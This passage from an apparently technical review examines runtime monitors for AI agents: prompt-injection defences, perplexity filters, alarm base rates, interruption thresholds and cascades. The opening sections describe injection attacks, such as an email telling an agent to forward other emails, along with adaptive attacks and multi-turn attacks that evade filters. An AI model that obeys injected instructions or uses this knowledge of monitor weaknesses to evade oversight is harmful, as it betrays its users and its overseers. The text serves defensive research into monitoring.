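The strongest of the eight defences they compared gave a second model the user's request and the agent's proposed tool call, but not the retrieved text, and asked whether the call made sense. It did not use perplexity. If a user asks for a summary and the agent tries to send an email, the mismatch is visible however ordinary the malicious text looks. The method can fail when the attacker wants something close to what the user requested, such as forwarding the same emails to a different address.

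The study also shows how much a test can overstate security when the attacker does not adapt. In 16 of 24 combinations of defence and attack, an attack developed against the defence did at least as well as one developed without it. A fixed set of old attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist injections. But new attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 succeeded in up to 94.6% of cases in one scenario.

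Perplexity filters can fail even against attacks that were not adapted to evade them. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (*Breaking the Assumptions*, 2026) collected 100 prompts designed to make models ignore their safety training, mostly from public sources such as online forums. They tested the prompts on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using five filter thresholds, which produced 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of them, including the 346 in which the attack succeeded. Fluent attack text can even have lower perplexity than typical user prompts, in which case lowering the threshold would flag harmless prompts first.

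The 3,000 records repeat the same 100 prompts, so they are weaker evidence than 3,000 independent prompts would be. With no detections among 100 independent prompts, the true detection rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. This hardly changes the conclusion, which agrees with the Gemini result for readable text. The filter's designers had also acknowledged that it fails on prompts written by people.

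Accumulating evidence over time did not solve the problem either. Pratap and colleagues tested a CUSUM alarm on 6,000 conversations in which the attacker spread a harmful goal over four messages. The alarm used a harmfulness score for each message instead of perplexity. It fired on 12.1% of the successful attacks and 15.1% of the failed ones. Each message looked harmless on its own, so CUSUM had little to add up.

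### Traces in the agent's own probabilities

Perplexity filters measure how surprising the input is. Fewer studies examine whether an attack on an agent detectably changes the probabilities of the agent's own reasoning and tool calls. An attack in readable text that gets past a filter could still change them, because an ordinary-looking sentence could put the agent in an unusual situation.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of recent emails, and one email contains an instruction to forward the others to a stranger. If the agent is equally likely to continue the summary or obey the email, the entropy at the token where it chooses is at least 0.69 nats. But if the agent accepts the instruction as genuine, the forwarding call may have a probability of 0.95, because the model predicts its next step from text that includes the instruction. The stranger's address would also be unsurprising, since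 the agent copies it from the email. A monitor would therefore be most likely to detect the problem when the agent is undecided, and it would have to check the token where the choice occurs.

Bhandari and Lingthep show that tool-call entropy can still predict errors while an agent is under attack. But they also count ordinary mistakes as errors. To detect attacks, an operator would need to know whether entropy separates calls that serve the attacker from calls that serve the user.

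Other defensive work uses activations instead of token probabilities. *PVDetector* (2026) searches a model's internal layers for signs that an input violates the policy of an agent built for one purpose, such as planning trips. Bhandari and Lingthep cite two more studies from 2026 that use activations to study exposure to injected instructions. Activations may contain signs of a conflict even when the model's next token is nearly certain.

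Token probabilities might be more useful in a comparison. The request contrast described earlier measures how much less probable a tool call becomes when the user's request is hidden. A monitor could instead hide the retrieved email and score the same call again. If a forwarding call was very probable with the email and very improbable without it, the email made the call probable. But many legitimate calls would show the same pattern, since an agent that books a flight may take the date from a message. The comparison would probably work better for the choice of tool than for the values in the call, and it would need testing against attackers who know about it.

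## What false alarms cost

False alarms come from healthy runs, so their number hardly changes as an agent improves, while the number of failures left to catch shrinks. CURA, the alarm that Kumar and colleagues built for computer-use agents, had a recall of 42.3% and a false-alarm rate of 6.6% per run on tasks where the agent failed about 20% of the time. If both rates stayed the same at lower failure rates, 10,000 runs would give:

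| Share of runs that fail | Failures | Failures caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 846 | 528 | 62% |
| 5% | 500 | 212 | 627 | 25% |
| 1% | 100 | 42 | 653 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 659 | 0.6% |

The alarm separates failures from successes equally well in every row. To make half of the alarms real at a failure rate of 0.1%, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.04% without losing recall. Certifying a rate that low at 95% confidence would take about 7,100 successful runs with no alarms.

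### Base rates in intrusion detection

People tend to overlook how much an event's rarity affects what an alarm means, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works out its consequences for software that detects computer break-ins. The paper assumes a small site that records 100,000 events a day, two of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 events for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, it would produce about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be real.

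Axelsson concluded that the main limit on intrusion detectors is how well they suppress false alarms, and that the acceptable rate in his scenario was below 1 in 100,000 events. In the published tests he examined, detectors that flag unusual behaviour, as a monitor of token-level surprise does, had false-alarm rates several orders of magnitude too high. Some detectors that look for known attack patterns came close to the required rate, but he left open whether they would do as well in practice.

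His limit assumes two intrusions a day, and most agents fail far more often than that. But a monitor that scores every command faces a similar problem. Suppose each run contains 50 commands, and 1% of runs contain one harmful command. Only 1 command in 5,000 is then harmful. If the monitor caught 70% of the harmful commands, it could fire on at most about 0.014% of the harmless ones for half of its alarms to be real.

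### Alarm fatigue

People who receive many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he turned to studies of control rooms in power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. He took them to suggest that most operators would lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. A security officer might then ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate. These are judgements from other industries, made before AI agents existed, so they don't set a precise limit on false alarms for people who review agents' work.

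If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the 695 alarms at a failure rate of 1% take 116 hours, or almost three hours for each failure found. At a failure rate of 0.1%, each failure found takes about 26 hours. Reviewer fatigue lowers the recall of the whole system. If reviewers dismiss half of all alarms without looking, they find only 21% of failures, although the monitor flags 42%.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It analyses policies that use waiting times as a compromise. Waiting can also make sense with an agent, as long as its next action is reversible.

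### When to interrupt an action

An operator can set the threshold by comparing costs. Let $p$ be the probability that an action will fail, given the monitor's score. Interrupting a failing action avoids a loss $L$, and interrupting a healthy one costs $C$. Interruption pays on average when:

$$p\,L > (1-p)\,C, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{C}{L+C}$$

This is a version of Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow set out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) for pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) gives a general form, in which the system should reject an input when the expected loss from classifying it exceeds the loss from rejecting it. If a failure causes a loss of $\ell$ and every interruption causes a loss of $\varepsilon$, the rule is to interrupt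 when $p\,\ell > \varepsilon$. The two versions agree because interrupting a failing action avoids the loss of $\ell$ but adds a loss of $\varepsilon$, so $L = \ell - \varepsilon$ and $C = \varepsilon$.

An agent is about to run a test script, and a failed run would waste 10 cents of computing. Replanning costs 2 cents, so it pays only if the probability of failure exceeds 20%, assuming the new plan always works. If the new plan works only half the time, replanning saves an average of 5 cents per run that would have failed, and the threshold rises to 40%.

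Suppose the agent is about to delete a production database. A mistake would cost $50,000, and asking a person first costs $50 in time and delay, so asking is worthwhile if the probability of a mistake is above 0.1%. A surprise score far too low to justify replanning can therefore be high enough to justify halting to ask.

The thresholds also show when a monitor is useful. Suppose 1% of actions would fail and a monitor has CURA's recall and false-alarm rate for each action. An alarm raises the probability of failure to 6.1%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 0.6%. The best policies are:

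| Action | Cost of interruption | Loss from failure | Threshold | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a test script | 2 cents | 10 cents | 20% | Never interrupt |
| Send an email to a customer | 5 dollars | 200 dollars | 2.5% | Interrupt on an alarm |
| Delete a production database | 50 dollars | 50,000 dollars | 0.1% | Always interrupt |

The monitor changes the decision only for the email. For the database, the harness should ask a person every time, because a 0.6% risk is still too high.

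The rule needs a probability that is correct for the conditions of use. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. The probability must also be specific to the alarm's score. Precision is an average over all scores above the threshold, and an alarm that only just crosses the threshold is usually less likely to be real than the average alarm.

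Operators often find it hard to assign a numerical loss to a failure. They can instead limit the error rate among the cases they accept, or set the share of cases they must accept. Franc and colleagues prove that the best strategy under either constraint has the same form as Chow's, a threshold on expected loss. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) gives a procedure for limiting the error rate. The procedure calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each candidate threshold, then picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the bound below the limit. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the limit is unattainable.

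Any such limit implies how many needless interruptions the operator will accept to avoid one failure. If the resulting threshold interrupts actions with a 5% chance of failure, that number is 19.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

The same costs determine whether an alarm is worth using at all. If $p$ now stands for the overall failure rate, the alarm pays only if its false-alarm rate is below:

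$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \text{recall} \times \frac{L}{C}$$

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) derives a detailed version of this formula for simulated robots. When an alarm fires, the robot stops, resets and starts again. The paper sets the cost of a reset at 1 and that of the time taken by a typical successful run at 0.1. With these values, immediately stopping a run that would fail saves only about 0.2, while a false alarm adds a reset and another attempt.

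The two main robot models failed on 11% and 14% of runs. At those rates, even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be better than never intervening only if it raised false alarms on less than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. For a real monitor, which measured how long the robot's arm had gone without moving far, the limit on one model was 1.0%. Its actual rate was 7.25%, so using it was worse than never intervening. A rule that stopped every unfinished run at step 168 also did worse than never intervening, but the difference was much smaller than the monitor's and could have been due to chance.

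These failures wasted time but broke nothing, so $L$ is unusually small. When the researchers had the same alarms trigger a short scripted recovery instead of a reset, the overhead fell by a factor of 3 to 13, although no monitor clearly beat doing nothing on the two main models.

### A gate for coding commands

Grotov and Malykh tested what happens when token signals control a coding agent. Their gate uses the small draft model described earlier to estimate whether a command will run without an error. If the estimate is too low, the gate blocks the command, adds a hint that it may fail and asks the agent to try again. The agent was Qwen3-Coder-480B, and the tests used SWE-Bench Verified and DA-Code, a set of data-science tasks:

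| Measure | SWE-Bench Verified | DA-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that failed, without and with the gate | 21% → 15% | 14% → 6% |
| Change in tokens per task | −14% | −19% |
| Tasks solved, without and with the gate | 49% → 44% | 64% → 63% |
| Failing commands blocked | 72% | 69% |
| Working commands blocked | 14% | 16% |

Command errors and token use fell on both benchmarks, but on SWE-Bench Verified the share of tasks solved also fell, by five percentage points. Tokens per solved task therefore fell by only about 4% there, compared with 18% on DA-Code. The five-point drop comes from a single run on 500 tasks. Treating the two conditions as independent gives a standard error of about three points, so chance could explain the drop.

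Grotov and Malykh give two reasons why fewer errors did not lead to more solved tasks: a new plan may not work either, and the gate blocks some good commands. The table suggests how much each contributed. Out of every 100 commands on SWE-Bench Verified, the gate would block 15 that would fail and 11 that would work. If the agent replaced each blocked command with one new command, the observed error rate of 15% implies that about a third of the replacements failed. The same calculation for DA-Code gives about 7%. Replanning therefore seems to have worked much better on DA-Code, where the success rate barely changed and more than half of the blocked commands would have worked.

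The agent's runs in the training data averaged about 33 tool calls. At that length, with a false-veto rate of 14% per command, the gate would block three or four working commands per run.

### How an accurate alarm can do harm

A correct prediction of failure helps only if the response improves the outcome. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model as a critic to predict whether an agent would fail. On tasks it had not seen, its AUROC was 0.94. When the critic estimated a probability of failure above 0.6, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or left the action in place and added a warning. On HotpotQA, the success rates were:

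| Agent | No critic | Undo and retry | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 68.7% | 66.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 36.7% |

Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, where an agent that already had the right answer often abandoned it.

Vasudev and colleagues describe the effect with two rates. The recovery rate $r$ is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and the disruption rate $d$ is the share of successful runs that it breaks. If a share $p$ of runs would fail without intervention, the change in the success rate is:

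$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

Intervention therefore helps when $p > d/(r+d)$. In a pilot on 50 simulated household tasks from the ALFWorld benchmark, Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time. The recovery rate $r$ was about 12% and the disruption rate $d$ about 56%, so the formula predicted a gain at any failure rate above 82%. In the full test, success rose by up to 2.8 percentage points. The estimate of $d$ rests on very few runs because the agent rarely succeeded in the pilot.

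Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than how well an agent copes with being corrected. In one comparison, Qwen3-8B had a success rate of 51% with the critic and 49% with random interventions at the same rate. But they also calculated that intervening only on runs that would otherwise fail could raise success by 4 to 8 points on HotpotQA. That gain comes from not disrupting runs that would have succeeded, so accuracy matters as well.

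The recovery rate is the monitor's recall multiplied by the chance that an interruption rescues a failing run. The disruption rate is the monitor's false-alarm rate multiplied by the chance that an interruption breaks a healthy run. Suppose 62 of 100 alarms occur on failing runs and 38 on healthy ones. If interruptions rescue 20% of the failing runs and break 40% of the healthy ones, the alarms rescue about 12 runs and break about 15.

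Some correct alarms are also unnecessary. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors by agents and found that the agents corrected 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. They corrected 55% of errors on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks. A perfect error detector that interrupted immediately would therefore have stopped many agents that were about to recover, although waiting is safe only while the error can still be undone.

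In other cases, failure is certain whatever the operator does. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agents to the same point in a task and compared three options: continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting. When the predicted probability of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. The failure score was not enough to separate these cases. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain that standard recalibration does little for decisions about when to abstain, because it rarely changes the order of the scores.

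Zhang and colleagues got better results by training a controller to predict the value of each option. On 300 new ALFWorld tasks, with the stronger GPT-5.4 available to take over, the controller handed over 35% of runs and 45% succeeded. Handing over whenever the predicted chance of failure was high meant handing over 48% of runs, but only 37% succeeded. Gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions. Training the controller also requires tasks that developers can replay many times, which many real systems don't allow.

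### Cascades

In a cascade, a signal that takes little compute only decides when to run a check that takes much more. A false alarm in the first stage then triggers a model call instead of halting the run, so the operator can set the first threshold much lower.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs fail. A token signal flags 80 of the failures and 30% of the healthy runs, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.83 allows if scores follow bell curves of equal width. A stronger model then reviews the flagged runs. It recognises 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of healthy runs:

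| Design | Runs reviewed by the stronger model | Failures caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token signal alone | 0 | 80 | 2,970 | 3% |
| Stronger model alone | 10,000 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Cascade | 3,050 | 72 | 59 | 55% |

The cascade cuts the stronger model's reviews and the false alarms by about 70% each, but misses 18 failures that the stronger model would have caught on its own. These figures assume that the two stages make independent mistakes, so the cascade will catch fewer failures if both miss the same confident, fluent errors. A different kind of check that takes little compute, such as Dubey's programs for comparing an agent's claims with its records, can run on every case and catch some failures that produce no surprise.

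The second stage can't recover failures that the first stage misses, so the operator should also review a random sample of unflagged runs. In this example, 20 of the 6,950 unflagged runs are failures, so a sample of 350 would contain about one failure on average. Measuring the first stage's recall in deployment therefore takes a large sample or a long time.

Cascades can also become harmful as the agent improves. Kumar and colleagues recovered 23 of 70 failures with a stronger model (a 33% recovery rate) but lost 8 of 290 successes (a 2.8% disruption rate). With these rates, the formula of Vasudev and colleagues gives a break-even failure rate of about 8%. If the agent failed less often than that and both rates stayed the same, the cascade would reduce the number of tasks solved. The exact figure is uncertain because outcomes vary between attempts.

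### Scoring confidence by its consequences

AUROC and calibration error don't measure how much harm mistakes do. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Behavioral Alignment Score, which is based on the choice between answering and abstaining. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$, where $t$ describes how cautious the user is. At $t = 0.5$ a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, and at $t = 0.9$ it loses nine times as much. Answering has an expected score at least as high as abstaining when the probability of being right is at least $t$, the same threshold as in the cost rule.

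BAS averages the result over all values of $t$ between 0 and 1, assuming that the model answers whenever its confidence $s$ is at least $t$. The score for one answer is:

$$U = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer is right} \\ s + \ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A wrong answer scores −0.19 at a confidence of 0.5, −1.40 at 0.9 and −3.62 at 0.99. A model that is right 90% of the time averages 0.67 if it always reports a confidence of 0.9, but only 0.31 if it always reports 0.999. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. Wu and colleagues prove that a model gets the highest expected score by reporting its true chance of being right.

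In a test of the stated confidence of 12 models, every model scored below zero on the factual questions of SimpleQA, which is worse than never answering. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o answered 11.7% of problems correctly and scored −5.06, while an open-weight GPT-oss model answered 75% correctly and scored 0.57.

BAS could also evaluate a monitor that converts token surprise into a probability of success. But it gives equal weight to all levels of caution and doesn't penalize abstention. An operator who knows the losses from an interruption and from a failure should use those values directly.

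### What a study should report

A study of a runtime monitor should report four results: recall at a fixed false-alarm rate per trajectory, precision at a realistic failure rate, lead time, and the net change in task success when the alarm triggers its response. Precision measured on benchmarks can be misleadingly high because agents often fail far more there than in ordinary use.

Lead time should run from the alarm to the last moment when the planned response can still work. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues looked for such moments in 66 failed runs by one robot model. Only 14 runs had a saved point from which the robot had an estimated chance of at least 50% of succeeding if it continued. When a scripted recovery was also available, 34 did. In runs the robot could still have completed by continuing, every real monitor gave its alarm too late more than half the time. But random alarms were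 too late in about 73% of such runs in three of the test settings, so a study should compare its lead times with those of random alarms.

Studies also need to control for the length of a run. In the robot tests, every failure lasted until the limit of 220 steps, so counting the steps after a run had ended separated failures from successes perfectly. One monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when the researchers used only the early part of each run.

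To measure the change in task success, researchers have to run the agent with and without the intervention, and ideally also with random interventions at the same rate. With a success rate near 50%, detecting a change of five percentage points with 80% power takes about 1,600 independent runs in each group.
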